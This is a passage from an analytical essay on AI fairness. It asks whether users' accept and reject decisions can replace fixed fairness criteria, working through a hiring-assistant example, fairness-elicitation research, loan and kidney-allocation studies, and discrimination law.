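They also measured two image generators without enforcement, using sequences of at least 40 images. For successful business leaders, both men and women reappeared within about five images. For poor people, women appeared much less often, so the limit would have had to be between 13 and 20 images. Some sequences of poor or overweight people left out whole ethnic groups.

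This shows that fixed criteria can apply to at least some open-ended generation. But the developer still has to choose the limit, and a loose one permits very uneven results. In the example with four groups, a generator could indefinitely show one group in 94% of images and each of the others in 2% without breaking the rule. Cheng and colleagues take the limit as given, so their method needs the kind of justification Zheng and colleagues ask for.

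### Whether poor evaluation is to blame

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue in *Position* that the main obstacle is how researchers test generative models. They gave one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four kinds of writing task about Christian and Muslim men and women, and counted stereotypes with a word list. The table gives the rate for whichever of the four groups fared worst.

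| Writing task | Highest stereotype rate in any group |
|---|---|
| Story continuation | 23% |
| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% |
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Human resources memo | 4% |

An auditor who flags any rate above 5% would fail the model on stories and pass it on memos. The worst rate ranged only from 9.4% to 12.5% across repeated tests with different random seeds, so most of the variation came from the task.

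Vladimirova and colleagues propose that developers publish a "Fairness Card" with every fairness claim. The card would list the prompts, the groups compared, the model's settings, the scoring method and how the test counted refusals. They admit that a developer could still pick prompts that favour its model, and that a card doesn't settle what counts as fair. They also argue that if local control and personalisation replaced general tests, people would still need comparable evidence on whether personalisation creates new inequities.

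The experiment supports fuller reporting, but it doesn't show that evaluation is the main cause of unfairness. The model may use more stereotypes in stories than in memos, in which case each audit is accurate for the use it tested. A recruiting firm should then care about the results for memos and applicant descriptions, and a publisher about the results for stories.

### Which uses still admit fixed criteria

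Fairness criteria fixed in advance apply to selection among real applicants, because the shortlist is a clear decision and the applicants' suitability is at least partly observable. The developer can monitor selection rates from the first day, predictive value once interviews have taken place, and error rates if some rejected applicants are interviewed too. These measures can't all be equal across groups, so someone has to decide which differences matter most. Smola and Smola suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring and equal error rates in criminal justice. Chouldechova also notes that the law may require equal selection rates in employment.

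Personalised assistants make these checks harder, because one recruiter's shortlists contain few people. If a recruiter has 40 applicants from each group and the assistant shortlists 20% of both, the measured gap between the groups is uncertain by about 18 percentage points. Pooling 100 such recruiters reduces this to about 2 points, but it could hide that one assistant favours group A and another favours group B. The developer should also check how much the gap varies between recruiters.

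Choosing which real candidates get an outreach message is a selection, so the group criteria apply to it. The developer can set narrower rules for the text of the messages, such as requiring the assistant to state the same salary when only the name in a candidate's file changes. This requirement is much weaker than counterfactual fairness, but it is easy to test and catches an obvious fault.

When a model invents people, developers can fix a fairness criterion only after someone has chosen a target and defended it for that use. No single criterion covers the range of outputs in open-ended advice, stories and conversation, but developers can still test for particular harms, such as stereotypes or unequal refusals. Where people can't agree on a target in advance, developers could try to learn what those people consider fair from their judgements of particular cases.

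## Whether users' decisions can replace fairness criteria

The case for replacing fixed fairness criteria with users' decisions has five premises:

1. No fixed criterion suits every use of a generative model.
2. Users know what they are trying to achieve.
3. Their accept and reject decisions reveal those goals.
4. A model can learn the goals from the decisions.
5. The resulting outputs wrong nobody else.

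If all five were true, a fixed criterion would only stop the model from giving people what they want. But the recruiter's shortlists can be unfair to candidates even if the assistant learns her goals perfectly.

### Whether different uses need different criteria

The claim that no fairness criterion suits every use has good support. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) count over 20 fairness measures, many of which conflict. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) say that some ideas of fairness have no simple formula, and that the researchers who write the formulas may not be the right people to define fairness.

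This is a reason to choose a criterion for each use, not to go without one. Someone who wants users' decisions to replace criteria could reply that whoever chooses the criterion has no more authority than the user. That is a reasonable reply when the result affects only the user. But when a recruiter draws up a shortlist, she and the candidates may disagree about what is fair, and relying on her decisions settles the disagreement in her favour.

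### What a recruiter's decisions reveal

The recruiter usually knows the vacancy better than the developer does, but she may be unaware of some of her reasons for accepting or rejecting candidates. For example, she might want a reliable engineer and, without noticing, treat a career break as a sign of unreliability. A model trained on her decisions would then learn both the goal and the prejudice.

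Even an unprejudiced recruiter leaves part of the assistant's fairness untested, because she only judges the candidates it shows her. In *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders*, Telukunta and Nadendla (2023) treat each person's opinion as the right answer and work out which fairness criteria a developer can check when people only agree or disagree with a system's decisions.

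Suppose the assistant shortlists 30% of the applicants from one group and the recruiter accepts 80% of them. By her own standards, the shortlist's predictive value is exactly 80%. But equal error rates also depend on how many of the applicants she would have accepted got onto the shortlist. She accepted 24% of all applicants and never saw the other 70%. If she would have rejected all of those, the assistant found 100% of the people she wanted. If she would have accepted all of them, it found only 24 out of 94, or 26%. In general, with a share $s$ of applicants on the shortlist and a disagreement rate $d$, the lowest possible figure is

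$$\frac{(1-d)\,s}{(1-d)\,s + (1-s)}$$

If the figures for a second group are the same, the gap between the groups could be up to 74 percentage points in either direction. Telukunta and Nadendla use the midpoint of the bounds as their estimate, which here would be zero. They report low errors in simulations based on 400 online workers' judgements of COMPAS, the criminal risk score. Still, an estimate of zero would falsely reassure a developer who had no decisions on the applicants left out.

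### How well a model serves different users

A model may also learn some users' goals much better than others'. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues, 2024) measures this with tools economists use for income inequality. One is the Kuznets ratio, which here divides the total error for the worst-served fifth of users by the total error for the best-served fifth.

Researchers took 1,000 people with very different tastes from a dataset of joke ratings and trained a model to predict a rating from the text of the joke alone. The errors for the worst-served fifth were about 4.8 times those for the best-served fifth. All of them had rated the same 100 jokes, so differences in the amount of data each person supplied don't explain the gap. As training went on, the average error fell but the largest error for any one user rose.

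The ratio can also mislead. A different way of rescaling people's ratings reduced it from 4.8 to 2.8, but the average error rose from about 0.26 to 0.89, and the gap between the best- and worst-served users rose from about 0.8 to 2.2. If these errors are on the same scale, the worst-served user was worse off, and the ratio improved only because the model also got worse for other people. Developers should therefore track the error for the worst-served users as well as the ratio.

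The joke model had no information about who was rating, which per-user training would supply. Gowaikar and colleagues tested something like this on a second dataset, in which 22 people compared street-view images of public spaces in Montreal. The ratio between the best- and worst-served fifths was about 1.4, and adding a learned vector for each user left it about the same. But the model was right only about half the time with or without the vectors, so the test provides little evidence about per-user training that works well.

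Unequal accuracy matters more when the model is supposed to learn what is fair. A fixed criterion applies equally to every recruiter's shortlists. If the assistant instead learned each recruiter's idea of fairness, candidates' protection would depend partly on how typical their recruiter's views were.

### Outputs that affect only the user

The argument for replacing fairness criteria with users' decisions is most convincing when an output affects only the person who accepts it. If the recruiter has the assistant summarise her own meeting notes, nobody else loses when she gets the format she likes. Even then, the training has to be per-user, because pooled training lets her decisions change other people's outputs, as when 80 recruiters preferred short messages and the other 20 got nothing they liked.

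She also needs something to choose from. Zameshina, Teytaud and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Generative Modeling*, suggest that image generators should produce several pictures and let the user pick one. If a generator produces a certain kind of picture with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ pictures is of that kind is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Zameshina and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on the faces that one generator produced, and it labelled 4.64% of them as black. A user who saw ten pictures would therefore have a 38% chance of seeing at least one black face. They then added a step that picked the picture with the highest estimated quality from up to 40 candidates. The share of black faces fell to 0%, and the share of white faces rose from about 72% to 81%.

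If a kind of picture has disappeared completely, showing the user more pictures or learning from their decisions can't bring it back. Quality scores were slightly higher for the largest ethnic group, so scoring narrowed one user's choice even though it had no stated connection to ethnicity. A user who wants the full range of pictures therefore still benefits from a check on what the generator offers.

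Most of the recruiter's outputs, however, also affect candidates.

### Candidates have no accept button

Suppose equal numbers of people from groups A and B apply, and the two groups are equally good. The recruiter accepts 60% of the candidates she sees from group A and 40% of those from group B. After each round, the assistant scales each group's exposure, meaning its share of the candidates she sees, by its acceptance rate. If group A's share is $s$, its next share is

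$$s' = \frac{0.6\,s}{0.6\,s + 0.4\,(1-s)}$$

The odds of seeing a candidate from group A rather than group B therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 each round.

| Rounds of training | Group A's share of exposure | Overall acceptance rate | Accepted per 100 shown, A and B | Group B's selection rate divided by group A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 30 and 20 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 36 and 16 | 0.44 |
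| 2 | 69% | 54% | 42 and 12 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 77% | 55% | 46 and 9 | 0.20 |

The recruiter doesn't become more biased. An audit of her decisions would find acceptance rates of 60% and 40% in every round, even as the candidates' chances moved further apart. Ordinary training can produce much the same result. With the KL penalty described earlier, a $\beta$ of 0.5, and the previous round's model as the reference, each round multiplies the odds by $e^{0.2/0.5}$, or 1.49.

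She also has no reason to complain, because the people she accepts are as good as before and her acceptance rate has risen by five points. Only group B is harmed, and its members can't reject a shortlist that leaves them out.

Even if the recruiter is at fault for accepting one group less often, a system without limits has to work for every recruiter who uses it. Chance can also start the process when the recruiter is fair-minded. If she would accept half of each group and judges 20 candidates from each, her recorded acceptance rates will differ by at least 20 percentage points about 27% of the time. Her later decisions would tend to correct the error, but only while she still sees enough candidates from both groups.

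### Turning judgements of fairness into limits

Another possibility, called fairness elicitation, is to ask people directly what they consider fair and make the model consistent with their answers. This keeps some of the appeal of learning from decisions, because people judge particular cases instead of writing a general rule.

Jung and colleagues have judges choose one of four answers for each pair of people: the two should get the same treatment, the first should do at least as well as the second, the second should do at least as well as the first, or there is no constraint. The model still learns who deserves a good result from data, not from the judges.

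Let $h(x)$ be the chance that the model gives person $x$ a favourable result. If a judge says that $x'$ should do at least as well as $x$, the model has to satisfy

$$h(x) - h(x') \le \gamma + \alpha$$

Here $\gamma$ is the difference the developer tolerates for every pair, and $\alpha$ is any amount by which this pair exceeds it. The developer also caps the average excess across all pairs at $\eta$, weighting each pair by the share of judges who asked for the constraint.

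For example, suppose the assistant has an 80% chance of shortlisting one engineer and a 50% chance of shortlisting another, who has similar skills but took a career break. Half of the judges say that the second engineer should have at least as good a chance as the first. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the excess is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2, which is multiplied by one half to give 0.1 because half of the judges asked for the constraint.

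The software then looks for the most accurate model within these limits. It repeatedly raises the penalties on the pairs whose limits the model exceeds and retrains the model. The final system chooses at random among the model versions from all rounds. Jung and colleagues prove that this gets close to the best accuracy the limits allow, provided the retraining step works well. They also prove that with enough data the limits hold for new people. Developers can combine the elicited limits with standard group criteria.

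Researchers tried the method with 43 undergraduates, who each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal record, but not whether the defendant had reoffended. They wanted the two defendants treated equally in 1,432 of the 2,150 judgements, about two-thirds.

Some students' constraints reduced accuracy very little. Others could be met only by giving up so much accuracy that the result was no better than mixing the best model with random guesses. Accuracy generally fell more for students who asked for more constraints, with a correlation of 0.69, but error rates still differed by nearly 8 percentage points among students with about 16 constraints each.

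Enforcing all 43 students' constraints exactly also left the model no better than this kind of mixture. But the developer could keep the unconstrained model's accuracy by allowing an average violation of about 25%. Jung and colleagues take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. This is encouraging for a developer willing to set some judgements aside, although the people who made them may object.

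The students were not defendants, and Jung and colleagues warn against using the students' answers to change COMPAS. They also measured the results on their training data. The study shows that the method works on real people's judgements, but not that the people affected would accept the limits it produces.

### What happened when lay people corrected loan decisions

Two research projects tested whether people without special training could make a loan model fairer. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2021), 388 people spent 20 minutes examining a model's decisions on 300 applications. They could mark each decision as fair or unfair and change the weight the model gave to facts such as income.

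The model accepted foreigners at 0.718 times the rate of citizens, compared with 0.854 times in the bank's original decisions, so training had widened the gap. Participants did seem to notice a problem, since on average 24% of their judgements on a foreigner's application were "unfair", compared with 16% for a citizen's. But 58% of the "unfair" judgements concerned citizens whom the model had accepted, and only 14% concerned foreigners whom it had rejected. Participants may have been objecting more to loans they thought the bank shouldn't make than to refusals of foreigners.

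When Nakao and colleagues combined the weight changes from all participants, the ratio rose to 0.814. But when they applied each person's changes separately, 115 of the 230 people who had changed weights improved the ratio, to 0.91 on average, and the other 115 made it worse, to 0.63 on average.

This is a serious problem for per-user training, because if each of these people had a personal loan model, half of the models would treat foreigners worse than the original did. The two halves differed clearly in the weights they gave to credit risk and type of loan, but not significantly in the weight they gave to nationality. Users can therefore harm a group without intending to and without changing the weight of the attribute that defines it, so asking them to ignore nationality wouldn't solve the problem.

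Taka and colleagues followed this with two studies of gender, marital status and age on a larger public dataset. In the first, 58 people marked decisions as fair or unfair, and most also suggested new weights. The researchers reversed the decisions marked unfair, added them to the training data and retrained the model.

Pooling everyone's feedback brought the groups' acceptance rates slightly closer together on all three characteristics. The ratio between the sexes, for example, rose from 0.76 to 0.77. The gap in true positive rates (the shares of creditworthy applicants accepted) shrank by about 7% on average. The gap in predictive value between the sexes started small but grew by 23% to 59%, depending on how the researchers used the feedback.

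With a separate model for each person, about a quarter of participants made the acceptance ratio between the sexes worse, and most of these also worsened it for marital status or age. Taka and colleagues found that participants' own age, gender or ethnicity had no effect on the results. A developer therefore couldn't use those characteristics to predict whose feedback would cause harm.

One explanation is that participants couldn't see the effects of their feedback. In the second study, 66 people saw the acceptance rates and error rates change after each correction and could undo their latest one. This didn't reliably help. Taka and colleagues also combined the participants' feedback into one model, with these results:

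| Characteristic | Acceptance ratio before | After "unfair" labels only | After labels and weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

In the personal models, feedback reduced the average gap in error rates between age groups by 5–7% but made the acceptance ratio between them 6–7% worse, so whether it made the models fairer on age depends on the criterion.

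The participants also disagreed about what fairness meant for loans. Of the 66, 31 said that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them, 25 said that protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged, and 9 said that similar people should get similar treatment. Many found the task confusing or too rushed, so a calmer setting might give better results.

Both projects had to use fixed measures to tell whether feedback had helped. A developer who entirely replaced fairness criteria with users' decisions could not distinguish the 115 people who narrowed the gap from the 115 who widened it.

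### Which criterion people's ratings follow

Researchers can also use people's judgements to find out which fairness criterion the public prefers, rather than to change a model. Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, using a tool that predicts whether a donated kidney will be accepted for a particular patient. They analysed the answers of 75 members of the public. Each saw ten donors, with ten possible recipients per donor, and rated from 1 to 7 how fair the tool was to people of different ages, sexes and races.

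The analysis assumes people weigh six group criteria when they give a rating, and estimates the weights that best reproduce the ratings. Equal accuracy got the most weight, between 0.38 and 0.48 depending on the characteristic. Equal false positive rates got between 0.19 and 0.37. Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, got almost none.

People generally rated the tool as fair, even though it had large gaps in equal opportunity. The analysis can explain this by giving that criterion no weight, but people may not have noticed the gaps, which would have been hard to see because usually only one or two of the ten patients for each donor had received the kidney. The calculation also failed to converge properly when it started from equal weights for all six criteria. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the public doesn't care about equal opportunity.

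Other surveys have had different results. The same paper cites a survey of 502 online workers who tended to prefer equal opportunity, and Nakao and colleagues cite research in which people's judgements of criminal and medical predictions best matched equal selection rates. Preferences may differ between uses, or the results may depend on how researchers ask the question.

Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, applied a similar analysis to a tool that US transplant surgeons use. It predicts how long a patient will wait for another kidney offer and how likely the patient is to die before then. The researchers compared three criteria:

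- *Independence*: the predictions are distributed in the same way in both groups.
- *Separation*: they are distributed in the same way among patients for whom surgeons made the same decision.
- *Sufficiency*: patients with the same predictions are equally likely to get the kidney, whichever group they belong to.

Separation and sufficiency got more weight than independence, most clearly for race, where the weights were 0.44 for separation, 0.42 for sufficiency and 0.14 for independence. The fitted ratings were 7 (completely fair) for gender and race, and 1 (completely unfair) for age.

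Age strongly predicts survival, so doctors have reasons to treat it differently. Telukunta and colleagues recommend explaining those reasons to the public. That would help if people misunderstood the medicine, but someone can accept that older patients don't live as long after a transplant and still think they deserve an equal chance of getting one. A developer can't tell from ratings alone whether people are making a factual mistake or disagreeing morally, so the developer should ask for their reasons before dismissing or adopting their judgements.

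The 2025 paper also tested the method on simulated raters. The method recovered their preference almost exactly when they all preferred independence. When they were split evenly among three criteria, the winning criterion changed from one run to the next. Elicitation can therefore find a shared opinion, but a divided panel needs an agreed procedure for reaching a decision.

### What discrimination law requires

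Some limits on the recruiter's assistant don't depend on anyone's preferences. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers and employment agencies from turning people away because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, with no exception for a recruiter's preferences or for software that has learned them.

Title VII also covers practices that look neutral but screen out one group much more than another. These are unlawful unless the employer can show that they are related to the job and consistent with business necessity. That would be hard to show for the assistant that moved group A's exposure from 50% to 77%, because the two groups were equally good. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it can't repeal Title VII.

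Nakao and colleagues overstate US law when they write that it treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as discrimination. Under the 1978 federal guidelines that the figure comes from, a lower ratio was evidence of a disproportionate effect, and employers could still try to justify the practice. In the exposure example, the ratio is 0.67 before any training and 0.20 after three rounds, so the employer would have reason to investigate from the start.

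Title VII also restricts the remedies, because it forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. It isn't obvious whether an assistant's ranking counts as such a test, so a developer should get legal advice before automatically raising one group's scores to meet a target.

The European Union's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, and Taka and colleagues note that the Act calls for regular assessment of such systems. None of these laws fully defines fairness, but they do rule out a system in which the recruiter's approval is the only test.

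### Three ways to combine decisions and limits

| Design | What the recruiter's decisions control | Who sets the limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions alone | Everything, including which candidates she sees | Nobody | Training can amplify her bias, and candidates can't correct it |
| Decisions within fixed limits | Style, job requirements and ranking, as long as the limits hold | The employer, within the law | The limits cover only the harms that someone anticipated |
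| Limits partly elicited from those affected | The same | The employer, with a panel of applicants | The panel may be divided or unrepresentative |

Decisions alone are enough for the recruiter's private notes, given per-user training and a reasonable variety of outputs. They are not enough for shortlists.

For shortlists, the employer could require each group's share of the candidates she sees to stay within 5 percentage points of its share of the qualified applicants. In the exposure example, this would cap group A's share at 55%. If a new version exceeded the limit, the developer would withdraw it and find out which decisions had caused the change. This is legally safer than changing candidates' scores according to their group.

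A limit on exposure doesn't remove the recruiter's own bias. With equal exposure, she still accepts only two people from group B for every three from group A. To raise that ratio to 0.8, the assistant would have to choose candidates by group to offset her behaviour, so that about 55% of those she sees are from group B. The employer would do better to examine why she accepts fewer of them, for instance by having her set the job requirements before she sees any names.

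The developer can also restrict what the assistant learns from a user's decisions about candidates. If she repeatedly archives people who lack a particular licence, the assistant could ask her to confirm that the job requires it, then apply that requirement to everyone. Her other rejections wouldn't affect which candidates she sees next. The assistant would learn more slowly, but a vague dislike of one group's profiles would be less likely to affect the ranking.

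The law and group criteria leave some questions open, such as how much a two-year career break should count. A panel of people who have applied for similar jobs could judge pairs of candidates, and Jung and colleagues' method could turn their judgements into limits. None of these studies tested such a panel on a hiring assistant. The students, loan participants and kidney raters mostly judged decisions about other people, and applicants might answer differently when their own chances are at stake.

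The employer would have to decide in advance who sits on the panel, what happens when its members disagree, and how large $\gamma$ and $\eta$ may be. The panel also shouldn't be able to vote to remove legal protections. Eliciting the limits from a panel changes who sets them, but the recruiter's accept and reject decisions still can't override them.
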